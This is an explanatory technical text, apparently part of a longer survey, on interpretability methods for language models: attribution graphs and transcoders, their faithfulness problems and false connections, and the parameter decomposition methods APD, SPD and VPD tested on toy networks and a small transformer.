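*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that attribution graphs were satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The figure is the researchers' own impression, which they say is hard to quantify. Even in the successful cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

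### How much of a graph has an explanation

The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output researchers can trace back to the prompt. Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from a latent and 20% from an error node. If the latent gets 75% of its input from prompt tokens and the rest from another error node, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

On one example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents scored 0.61, while a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents scored 0.37. Cross-layer transcoders also did better on average.

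A second score, completeness, gives partial credit for each step instead of requiring an unbroken path. On the same prompt, the two methods had almost the same completeness, at 0.80 and 0.78, so the gap in their replacement scores may come mostly from the number of steps. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If error nodes supply a fifth of the input at every step, the shorter path keeps about 60% of the influence and the longer one about 44%. This rough calculation supports the explanation that cross-layer transcoders score well largely because they take fewer steps, which is an improvement only if the original model also takes few steps.

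In some graphs, the error nodes hide everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malicious software, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal.

Graphs also leave out inactive latents, which can matter as much as active ones. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar people suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" latents are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant latents by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". This works when researchers already suspect which comparison to make, but the main attraction of attribution graphs was that they didn't require a hypothesis.

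Transcoders also share some of SAEs' faults. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents were also more specific in larger transcoders. Researchers compensate for this splitting by grouping related latents into supernodes by hand, which takes time and probably loses information.

Polysemantic units also reappeared. On a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays, the 18-layer model's graph has one path from the word "sport" to sports in general and another from Jordan's name to basketball. But the latents that respond to the name form a complicated mixture, much like the one Nanda and colleagues found when they studied factual recall with neurons. One of these latents responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan".

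### Why the model attends to a word

The largest gap in these graphs is in explaining attention, because the attention patterns are frozen. A graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why a head attended to the earlier word.

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph has edges directly from the first "Sally" to the prediction. The graph omits the interesting step, in which an attention head attends to "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this mechanism in two-layer models by examining the attention weights, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is in this case a kind of step backward.

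The gap is more serious when nobody can guess the mechanism. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C, Haiku answers B. The graph attributes this answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers searched manually and found three latents that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these latents affect the answer. How the attention heads use them was still partly conjecture.

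Ameisen and colleagues suggested extending attribution to the attention scores themselves. Before the scores become proportions, a head computes each one by multiplying a reading of the current position by a reading of an earlier position. Both readings are linear, so if each position's activations are a sum of latents, the score is

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of latent i at the current position, bⱼ is the activation of latent j at the earlier position, and cᵢⱼ is a fixed number from the head's weights. Suppose "this word is Aunt" has an activation of 2, "the previous word was Aunt" has an activation of 3, and cᵢⱼ is 0.5. This pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score, which would explain why the head attends to "Sally".

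The Anthropic team later added attributions of this kind to its graphs, but they involve a large number of terms. With about 100 active latents at each position, a single head has about 10,000 pairs of latents for every two positions. Several heads may also share one computation, in which case the terms for any one of them could be misleading.

### The right output by the wrong route

An SAE only has to describe activations, but a transcoder is supposed to describe a computation. It can therefore make a new kind of error, which is to match the network's output while computing it differently. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it reproduces both the output and how the network computes it. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a short note he calls very preliminary, Olah (2025) admits that he had underappreciated how radical the change from representation to computation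 was.

Olah's toy layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It needs two ReLU units for each number, since

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs with mostly zero entries learned almost exactly these units. When one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that detects this input and outputs the whole answer. The real layer has no such mechanism and processes this input like any other.

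The extra latent appears because it lowers the sparsity penalty. The faithful solution has three active latents on the repeated input, while the memorised one has only one.

For example, suppose the extra latent has the value ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes (1, 1, 1) to the first three outputs. On the repeated input, its value is 1 and the answer is correct. If the second number drops to 0.5, the correct answer is (1, 0.5, 1), but the latent gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An attribution graph for the repeated input would also be wrong, because it would attribute the first output equally to all three inputs, when that output depends only on the first input.

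Olah's proposed remedy compares Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the three numbers above, the true table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising latent's table has ones everywhere. The six off-diagonal entries are each wrong by 1, so the total squared difference is 6. When Olah added a penalty for this difference to the training loss, the memorising latent disappeared, although the latents for the three repeated numbers remained slightly distorted.

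Using this penalty on a language model would be harder. A transcoder can produce a misleading match to a Jacobian by using latents that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also expects superposition to add many small terms to a real layer's Jacobian that a good transcoder should not copy.

Per-layer transcoders can misrepresent a network's mechanism only to a limited extent, because each one has to match the true activations after a single nonlinear step. Cross-layer transcoders relax that limit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a toy network that computes a logical function in known steps, and finds that a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps.

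The Dallas example shows how the training loss could favour merging two steps into one latent. Suppose one layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and the next turns "Texas" into "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder can use one latent for each step, or a single Dallas latent that writes "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty on a latent depends on its activation and on the length of the vector formed by concatenating its decoder directions. If each direction has length 1, the single latent's vector has length √2, or about 1.41, while two separate latents have a total length of 2. At low activations the penalty is roughly proportional to length. At high activations it levels off, so the total depends mostly on the number of active latents. The single latent has the lower penalty in both cases.

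Replacing Texas with California partway through Haiku's computation changed the answer, so the model was not relying only on the shortcut. The cross-layer graph included the Texas step, which shows that training doesn't always remove real steps. But for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a chain in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce one another, and this chain was missing from the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer version is unfaithful if the model really works this way.

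They also tested faithfulness more generally by making the same change to the local replacement model and to the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and errors in the size of the effects grew faster in larger transcoders. However, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first latent. Graphs are therefore fairly reliable for identifying which latents influence one another, but unreliable for predicting the size of an effect many layers later.

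### Addition as a lookup table

Ameisen and colleagues could check their latents most thoroughly on addition, because they could run Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, the graph has several parallel paths. On one, latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a latent for that pair of digits, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, for example as near 92, and together the paths give 95.

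When the researchers inhibited the "ends in 6" latents, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the "ends in 9" latents should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

The latents for pairs of digits work like cells in a lookup table. Some intermediate step like this is necessary, for the same reason that adding up evidence from two names could not identify Michael Jordan. A latent that is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no single latent can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers.

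A transcoder latent always writes the same direction, so a transcoder can represent a rule with many possible outputs only as a list of cases. For a rule about the last digits of two numbers, there are 100 ordered pairs to cover. The network's own neurons also write fixed directions, so the network must take an intermediate step too, but it doesn't necessarily have one unit for each pair.

This problem led researchers to try mixtures of linear transforms, which imitate an MLP layer with a set of small matrices instead of single directions. Only a few matrices are active on any one input, and each active matrix multiplies the input, so its output varies with the input. Suppose a model represents the ten last digits as evenly spaced points on a circle. Adding 9 turns every point by nine tenths of a full circle, and one matrix can do this for all ten digits. Ten matrices, one for each last digit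 of the second number, would replace the 100 cells of the table. However, a matrix is harder to describe than a direction, and, as with transcoders, the mixture can match the layer's output without using the same mechanism.

The addition study also showed that labels based only on text examples can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first mistook the latent for 6 and 9 for one that responds to sums ending in 5. They found the mistake because they could plot the latent's activation on every possible sum. Researchers can't do the same for a latent that responds to some kinds of harmful request, because they can't list every possible input.

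### False connections

Transcoders were attractive because the direct connection weights between latents don't depend on the input text. In principle, someone could derive a general explanation from these weights without studying prompts one at a time. Superposition makes this harder because it creates connections that the network never uses, which Olah, Turner and Conerly call interference weights.

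Suppose a layer has one real connection, which reads feature A and writes the same amount of feature B, so its strength is 1. Feature A′ has an overlap of 0.3 with A, and feature B′ has an overlap of 0.3 with B. When A′ has the value 1, the layer reads 0.3 along A and writes 0.3 along B, which amounts to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 along B′. The calculated weight from A′ to B′ is therefore 0.09, though no mechanism links the two.

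A false connection of this size is small next to a real one of 1, but a layer has many real connections. If about 120 of them each contribute 0.09 to the weight between A′ and B′, with random signs, the total typically has a magnitude of around 1, as strong as a real connection.

Ameisen and colleagues met this problem in the 18-layer model. They listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected latents had no apparent link with games. They then multiplied each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two latents are active together:

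(average of a × b) / (average of b)

where a and b are the activations of the earlier and later latents. A pair that is never active together scores zero, which removes connections that have no effect on real text. Many more of the remaining connections made sense, and the most plausible ones from the first list, such as one with a latent for ultimate frisbee, were still there.

After the correction, some connections with tiny weights ranked high because their latents often activated together, so the ranking depended as much on the text as on the network. The correction can also remove real connections. If one latent always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the weight responsible gets a score of zero.

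The raw weights were easier to read when the researchers kept only the latents that Haiku uses for two-digit addition. Most of the connections then made sense, and they matched a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Interference matters less in such a narrow domain because far fewer latents can be confused with one another.

### Features of the activations or features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a more general reason to expect such trouble. It argues that splitting up a network's activation spaces in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure. Researchers want features of the model, which its own computations use, and the two kinds of features may differ.

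Suppose a layer represents four colours and four shapes, each with its own direction, all at right angles. A red square is the sum of the "red" and "square" directions. In one network, the next layer processes colour and shape separately, so the natural description has eight features. In another, the next layer has a unit for each of the 16 combinations. The first layer's activations are identical in both networks, so studying them alone can't show whether a description with eight features or 16 fits better.

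SAE training would favour the 16 combinations regardless of which network produced the activations. If both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, the sparsity penalty is √2 (about 1.41) for a single "red square" latent and 2 for separate "red" and "square" latents.

In the discussion under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader objected that one could in principle notice that the activations split neatly into two parts. The reply was that the activations may have this structure without the model using it. In the same exchange, the argument was acknowledged to be inconclusive, which is why the title contains "may be".

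The evidence supports the milder version. Braun and colleagues' SAE used 593 latents for a direction with almost no effect on the output, so those latents clearly captured a feature of the activations. But latents from such methods can also match something the model uses. About 100 SAE latents accounted for most of a model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, and swapping the Texas latents for California ones changed Haiku's answer to match.

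Part of the argument doesn't apply to transcoders, because they are fitted to a layer's input and output together. The next layer's inputs and outputs contain the information needed to tell the two networks apart, since only one network computes something from each combination. Olah's absolute-value example shows that a transcoder may still not learn the true mechanism from this information. His transcoder learned the layer's true mechanism on random data, but once one combination became common, the sparsity penalty favoured a separate latent for it.

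Olah considers the weights a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms. One obstacle he points out is that different weights can carry out the same computation. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change what the layer computes.

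## Splitting the weights of toy networks into components

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The goal is a split in which the network needs only a few components on any one input. These components are parts of the network itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder is a second model that researchers fit to the network's activations.

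In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They join all of a network's weights into one long vector and look for mechanisms among vectors of the same length. A mechanism's vector can include weights from many neurons, attention heads or layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, they expect a single vector to contain that fact. Removing the vector should then make no difference on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

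They attributed the change to faults in sparse autoencoders: latents that split into other latents, large reconstruction errors, absorption, and the unexplained arrangement of latents' directions. Google DeepMind published its disappointing results on harmful prompts two months later, so those results did not influence the change.

### Faithful, minimal and simple

Braun and colleagues set three requirements for a decomposition:

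- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality: on any input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each component has as low a rank as possible, added up over all the weight matrices.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction in its input space and writes to one direction in its output space.

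The earlier example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, meets all three requirements. Let W be the matrix that turns three feature values into two activations. Its columns are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the network's output is ReLU(WᵀWx). Each of the three components keeps one column of W and has zeros in the other two. If only the first feature is present, the full network recovers it exactly, because the ReLU removes the interference. The first component alone gives the same output without interference. The network therefore needs only one of the three components for this input, and each component has rank one.

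Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, returns at most as many pieces as the matrix's rank. W has rank two, so it cannot be split into all three this way.

### Choosing components by attribution

The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), has to work out which components matter on each input. Testing every combination of components would take far too many runs, so APD uses an estimate. For a network with one output, the attribution of component c is

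|Σᵢ gᵢ Pᵢ|

where gᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with weight i, and Pᵢ is component c's share of that weight. With several outputs, APD takes the root mean square of these values.

In each training step, APD runs the original network and calculates the attributions. It adds up the k components with the largest attributions, runs the network again with the sum as its weights, and adjusts the components to bring the second output closer to the first. A second loss term pushes the sum of all components towards the original weights, and a third pushes the active components towards lower rank.

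Three weaknesses limited this procedure to toy networks. One is that every component is as large as the whole network. The small transformer described at the start has about 28 million weights in its matrices, so 10,000 components would require storing about 280 billion numbers.

The estimate can also be badly wrong, because it extrapolates from tiny changes. Suppose an attention head gives two positions scores of 20 and 0, so that almost all attention goes to the first. A small change to the score of 20 barely changes the attention, so a component that supplies the whole score gets an attribution close to zero. Yet removing that component would cut the first position's share from nearly 100% to 50%.

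Finally, the user has to choose k, the number of active components, even though the method is supposed to discover it. Braun and colleagues often had to tune this and other settings extensively before APD found the right answer.

### Three toy experiments with APD

The first experiment used two versions of the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, one with five features in two dimensions and the other with 40 features in ten. As in the three-feature example, the expected components are the columns of W. APD found them, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between each column and its best-matching component. These components were 7 to 11% too short, which resembles the shrinkage in sparse autoencoders. Training was brittle on the smaller version and worked only after a change to the attributions that didn't help elsewhere.

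In the second experiment, a network with 50 ReLU neurons received 100 inputs, each of them zero 99% of the time, and had to return

xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

for every one. A direct route around the neurons supplies the first term. One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so the obvious solution handles 50 inputs and ignores the rest. The trained network did better than that, treating all 100 inputs about equally and getting each roughly right. For an input of 1, where the correct output is 2, it returned about 1.6. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation.

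They gave APD 130 components, because some become permanently inactive in training, and it found one for each of the 100 inputs. To test these components, they removed half of all the components at random. The output barely changed when the components for the active inputs were kept, but the error rose sharply when they were removed. Some components also did part of the computation for a second input.

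The choice of k affected how cleanly the components separated the inputs. On average, one input was active at a time, which suggests a k of 1, but with that setting more components handled two inputs each. With a k of 1.28, the value used for the main results, the computation for some inputs was spread over several components. Requiring every component to have rank one in each layer largely removed both problems.

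The third experiment split the 50 neurons between two layers. APD again found components for single inputs, each using neurons in both layers, but more components handled two inputs than before.

Braun and colleagues also tested APD on a network they had written by hand to compute four trigonometric functions, with ten neurons for each. It is the only one of their networks whose mechanisms are known with certainty, because it was not trained. APD recovered the four functions approximately but assigned some weights to the wrong component. The published result is the best of many runs, and small changes to the settings made APD fail.

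### Whether 50 neurons compute 100 functions

The second experiment appeared to show that APD could separate computations in superposition. In this kind of computation, a network works out new features with fewer neurons than features, which is more than storing many features in a few dimensions. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* constructs a one-layer network that does this for a logical task, detecting every pair of features that are present together. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of such tasks, computing the results requires a wider network than storing them. An example of a network that learned to do this in training would therefore be valuable.

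Braun and colleagues were already unsure that their network performed computation in superposition. They suspected that it relied less on rare inputs than such computation should, and called what it did "compressed computation" to avoid claiming too much.

In June 2025, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* gave a reason to doubt it. Stefan Heimersheim, one of the main contributors to APD, supervised the work.

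The explanation is that the direct route around the neurons mixes the inputs slightly. Each input has its own random direction in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, and the network reads each output along the same direction as its input. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so when one input is 1, each of the other 99 outputs picks up a false signal of about that size. The correct outputs don't contain these signals, so training pushes the weights toward cancelling them as well as computing ReLUs.

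*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* separates reducing noise from computing the ReLUs. The network's advantage over the 50-neuron solution grew with the size of the overlaps and vanished when the researchers removed them. The network did better because it reduced noise, not because it computed 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

This doesn't invalidate the components that APD found, because removing some of them harmed the output and removing others didn't, whatever the network was computing. But the experiment no longer shows that parameter decomposition can separate computations in superposition, and it's less certain that "one mechanism per input" is the right answer to compare the components with. The networks with several layers have the same task and random directions, so the same doubt probably applies to them. It doesn't affect the toy model of superposition,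 which only stores features.

### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

Faithfulness and minimality still allow decompositions that explain nothing. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1, and someone writes it as 1 + 5 − 5. The parts add up to the weight, and the first part alone reproduces the output, so the other two appear to be unneeded. For an input of 1, the outputs are:

| Parts kept | Output |
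|---|---|
| 1, 5 and −5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | 6 |
| 1 and −5 | −4 |

The two spare parts can be removed together but not separately, because each cancels the other's effect. If they did nothing, either could be removed alone.

The same trick works on a large scale. Suppose someone trains 99 small networks, each good at one task, without looking at how the original network does any of them. The hundredth component is then the original weights minus the sum of the other 99. The 100 components add up to the original weights, and one component is enough for any of the tasks, but we can't learn anything from them about how the original network works.

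Braun and colleagues therefore require that the output stay the same when any combination of the unneeded components is wholly or partly removed. APD enforces this only indirectly. In the example with one weight, the attributions are 1, 5 and 5. If k is 1, APD keeps one of the two components with an attribution of 5. The output is then 5 or −5, and training steers APD away from this decomposition. This protection depends on accurate attributions.

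### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tests the requirement directly. The three did most of the work on their method, SPD, at Apollo Research and released it in June 2025, after moving to the interpretability company Goodfire.

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece needs only 3,840 numbers to specify the direction it reads from and the direction it writes to. SPD allows more subcomponents than the matrix's rank, which is necessary to handle superposition.

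Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which is how much the network needs it on a given input. The network needs all of the subcomponent when g is 1, and any amount of it can be removed when g is 0. Measuring g exactly would take too many runs, so a very small neural network predicts it from the subcomponent's activation on that input.

SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number, called a mask,

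m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 0.8 keeps between 80% and 100% of its size. One with g = 0 can keep any share. SPD runs the network with these masked weights and trains the subcomponents and the predictions of g so that the output matches the original. A separate penalty pushes every g towards 0, since otherwise a prediction of 1 for everything would be a perfect solution.

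In the example of 1 + 5 − 5, giving the spare parts a g of 0 makes the masked weight 1 + 5m₂ − 5m₃. For an input of 1, the average squared error is then 25 × (1/12 + 1/12), or about 4.2. If g is 1 for all three parts, the error is zero but the total importance is 3. A single part of 1 also gives no error and has a total importance of only 1, so training favours it.

Even 20 parts can be kept or removed in about a million combinations. SPD draws new masks at every training step, so it tests many of these combinations over time but seldom the worst one. Later work on a language model therefore added adversarial masks.

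### What SPD found in the toy networks

On the toy model of superposition, SPD recovered the columns more accurately than APD:

| Network | Method | Cosine with true column | Length relative to true column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

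The shrinkage disappeared because SPD penalises a subcomponent's importance and not its size.

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, between the two steps of these networks. In the smaller version, a transcoder could learn a separate latent for each of the five features passing through, although the matrix treats them all alike. APD failed on this network, but SPD found five subcomponents for the columns of W and only two for the identity matrix, the fewest that can add up to it. SPD's other subcomponents shrank to almost nothing.

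Because of these requirements, SPD doesn't split the identity matrix into five pieces. Suppose the five features are evenly spaced vectors of length one, and each piece reads and writes along one of them. When one feature is present, one piece is enough, whereas the correct solution needs two. But the five pieces add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, so the decomposition also needs filler of −1.5 times the identity. When random masks switch parts of that filler back on, the output is wrong.

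This is good evidence for a claim Braun and colleagues had made on theoretical grounds. They argued that parameter decomposition avoids the feature splitting seen in sparse autoencoders because its components have to add up to a fixed set of weights.

In the toy network for compressed computation, SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per input. It could not have found more because this run allowed only 100, but it also found 100 in the two-layer network, where 400 were allowed. In a network with three layers, 51 neurons and 102 inputs, which had been too hard for APD, SPD found 102 groups of subcomponents that each spanned all three layers. The results for the deeper networks varied with the random starting point.

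The two methods disagree about the matrix leading out of the neurons. APD split it into about 100 components, roughly one per input. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together whatever the input, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as one component of rank 50. They conclude that APD's result was wrong because of a poor choice of k. They are probably right, since SPD reproduces the network's computations more closely. But they say they were originally unsure which answer to expect, so this matrix did not test SPD against a known mechanism. The hand-written network would have allowed such a test, but they do not report results on it.

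SPD is also sensitive to one setting, the strength of its penalty on importance. If the penalty is too weak, one input activates many subcomponents. If it is too strong, the matrix leading out of the neurons splits into about 100 pieces, much as it did under APD. Too strong a penalty also pushes the importances of needed subcomponents well below 1 and raises the output error, so a researcher can notice the problem without knowing the correct decomposition. For networks whose mechanisms are unknown, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, and checking that SPD recovers it.

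### Whether mechanisms add up

Both methods assume that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights. This is not guaranteed, because a network's output is not a sum of what its weights do separately.

In a network with two layers of one weight each, the output is the input times both weights. If mechanisms A and B each have a weight of 1 in both layers, each alone multiplies the input by 1. Adding their weights gives 2 in each layer, which multiplies the input by 4, whereas adding their outputs would give only 2 times the input. The extra 2 comes from A's first weight multiplying B's second, and B's first multiplying A's second.

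In a wide network, these cross terms can be small. They vanish if the direction B's part of the second layer reads from is at right angles to the direction A's part of the first layer writes to. If the directions overlap only slightly, as in superposition, a ReLU may remove what remains. Braun and colleagues note that existing theoretical constructions for computing in superposition add mechanisms in this way, up to a small amount of noise. Their toy networks also passed the test in which unneeded components are removed at random. They regard it as an empirical question whether larger networks do the same.

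Backup mechanisms also make SPD's importance values ambiguous. If two parts of a network can each produce the right answer alone, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both does. SPD has to give at least one of them a high importance, but the requirement doesn't determine which. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a network may compensate for an ablation, so that a subcomponent counts as causally important even though the output doesn't depend on it.

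The function g may also lack information it needs, because each prediction uses only the subcomponent's own reading, while a later layer may determine whether that reading affects the output. SPD would then count some subcomponents as needed when they are not.

### Where one component ends

Rank is a questionable measure of simplicity because it depends on how a network divides its work into layers. A computation that uses one rank-1 matrix in one network might be spread over two layers in another, for a total rank of 2. APD would treat the second version as more complicated, although both do the same thing. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that doesn't depend on layers, but they have only a speculative candidate. Olah's example of rescaling a neuron's weights doesn't cause this problem because it doesn't change the ranks.

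SPD avoids measuring rank by starting with rank-one subcomponents, each confined to a single weight matrix. Researchers still have to work out which subcomponents belong to the same mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues leave an algorithm for this to later work, since they could see the groups in their toy networks without one.

Braun and colleagues had proposed grouping rank-one pieces into components by choosing the shortest description of what is active on each input. Suppose naming one of 1,024 components takes 10 bits, and recording the strength of each rank-one piece takes another 8. Two separate pieces take 36 bits when both are active and 18 when only one is. A single component containing both takes 26 bits in either case. Merging them saves 10 bits when both are active and adds 8 when only one is, so it shortens the description on average if both are active in more than 44% of the cases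 where either is.

If recording a strength takes 16 bits instead of 8, the threshold rises to 62%. Two pieces that are active together half the time therefore form one component at 8 bits and two at 16. Braun and colleagues accept that the number of bits sets the resolution of the decomposition. At one extreme every component has rank one, and at the other the whole network is a single component.

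The 50 subcomponents leading out of the neurons are easy to group because they are always active together and belong in one group at any precision. Subcomponents that are only sometimes active together have no obvious grouping, so the number of components in a network depends partly on a setting that researchers choose.

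## Parameter decomposition of a small language model

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) recovered the expected parts of toy networks, but a fault became clear only when researchers tried it on language models. SPD tests which subcomponents a network needs by shrinking the apparently unneeded ones at random. A decomposition could pass this test and still do worse than chance when someone carefully chose which of those subcomponents to remove.

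In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Goodfire published in May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues apply their method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), to the small transformer described at the start. VPD trains subcomponents to withstand the most damaging removals the researchers can find.

### Masks that do the most damage

Random removals can miss a fault because small errors cancel. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each change an output, 50 by +0.1 and 50 by −0.1, so the changes add up to zero when all are present. If each is scaled down by a random amount, the total is typically about 0.3. Keeping the 50 positive ones and removing the 50 negative ones gives a total of 5, but random draws will practically never produce that combination.

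VPD multiplies each subcomponent by the same kind of mask as SPD,

m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is the subcomponent's causal importance, a learned estimate of how far the network needs it on this input. Like SPD, VPD draws r at random between 0 and 1, but it also searches for the values of r that push the network's output furthest from the original. It calculates how the error changes with each r, moves every r a little in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. A subcomponent with g = 1 is out of reach, because its mask is 1 whatever r is. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the damage.

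A thorough search at every training step would take too long, so VPD starts from the previous step's values of r and updates them three times. To judge a finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues run a new search that uses the same values for every text in a batch. This favours faults that affect many texts over chance failures on a single text.

### A penalty on frequent use

A rank-one subcomponent can still do two unrelated jobs. In some decompositions, one job seemed to go with strongly positive readings and the other with strongly negative ones. SPD's penalty does not favor separating them, because the total importance is the same either way. If each job matters at four positions in a batch, the total is 8 whether one subcomponent does both jobs or two subcomponents do one each.

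VPD therefore adds a second penalty for each subcomponent, roughly

s log₂(1 + s)

where s is its total importance over the batch. The shared subcomponent now costs 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4, while the two separate ones cost 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6. One justification is that an error in a frequently used subcomponent does harm on more inputs, so describing it precisely enough takes more bits. But Bushnaq and colleagues settled on the formula largely by trial and error, and they aren't confident that it is the best choice.

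VPD also estimates importance differently from SPD. SPD used only the subcomponent's own reading. VPD uses a transformer that takes as input the activations entering all 24 weight matrices, at every position in the text. Going by its published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Each explanation may involve few subcomponents, but they are selected by a large network that has not itself been explained.

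SPD split a matrix in a toy network into too many pieces when its importance penalty was too strong. It had allowed masks to fall slightly below zero, and the excess splitting largely disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues prevented this.

### How well the subcomponents reproduce the model

The main run allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. At an average position, 205 had an importance above zero: about 45 in the first layer, 19 in the second, 50 in the third and 92 in the fourth. VPD doesn't split the token table, which holds 39 million of the model's 67 million weights.

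The original model has a loss of 2.71 on new text. With every subcomponent at full size, the loss is 2.72, so the subcomponents together almost equal the original weights. Random masks raise the loss to 2.84. Using the importances as masks, which removes everything VPD labels unneeded, raises it to 2.99. The model then typically gives the correct next token a probability of 5.0%, about a quarter less than the original model's 6.7%.

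Restoring every subcomponent with an importance above zero to full size lowers the loss only to 2.94. Random masks do better because they also keep part of each subcomponent whose importance is zero. Those subcomponents must therefore contribute something together, even though VPD classifies each one as unneeded.

Bushnaq and colleagues also report pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of its training computation that the original model had used when its loss matched the decomposed model's. This share is 82% with all subcomponents at full size, 27% with random masks and 9% with the importances as masks. A small increase in loss lowers it sharply because a model improves slowly late in training. In this case, the last 0.01 reduction in loss took about 18% of the computation.

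For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison is too loose to show which method loses less, although VPD's figures look good next to this because it replaces the matrices in every layer. The same rise in loss can correspond to very different percentages in two models, depending on how long each trained for its size. The small model trained on about 52 billion tokens, nearly 800 for every weight, and they warn that GPT-4 may not have had a comparable balance of size and training. The two models also differ enormously in scale.

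### Comparison with transcoders

The comparison with transcoders is more direct because it uses the same model for both methods. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, then replaced all four MLP layers at once with each method's version. At the same level of sparsity, VPD raised the loss less, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per module, active parts per MLP layer or active weights. The choice of measure matters because a cross-layer latent writes to several layers and VPD needs two matrices for each MLP layer.

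But VPD had been trained to reproduce the network's output, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer's activations. So Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders on the output as well. They had to choose whether each transcoder would receive the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. They also trained some transcoders one layer at a time, with the rest of the model intact. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

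| Method | tested as trained | tested under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
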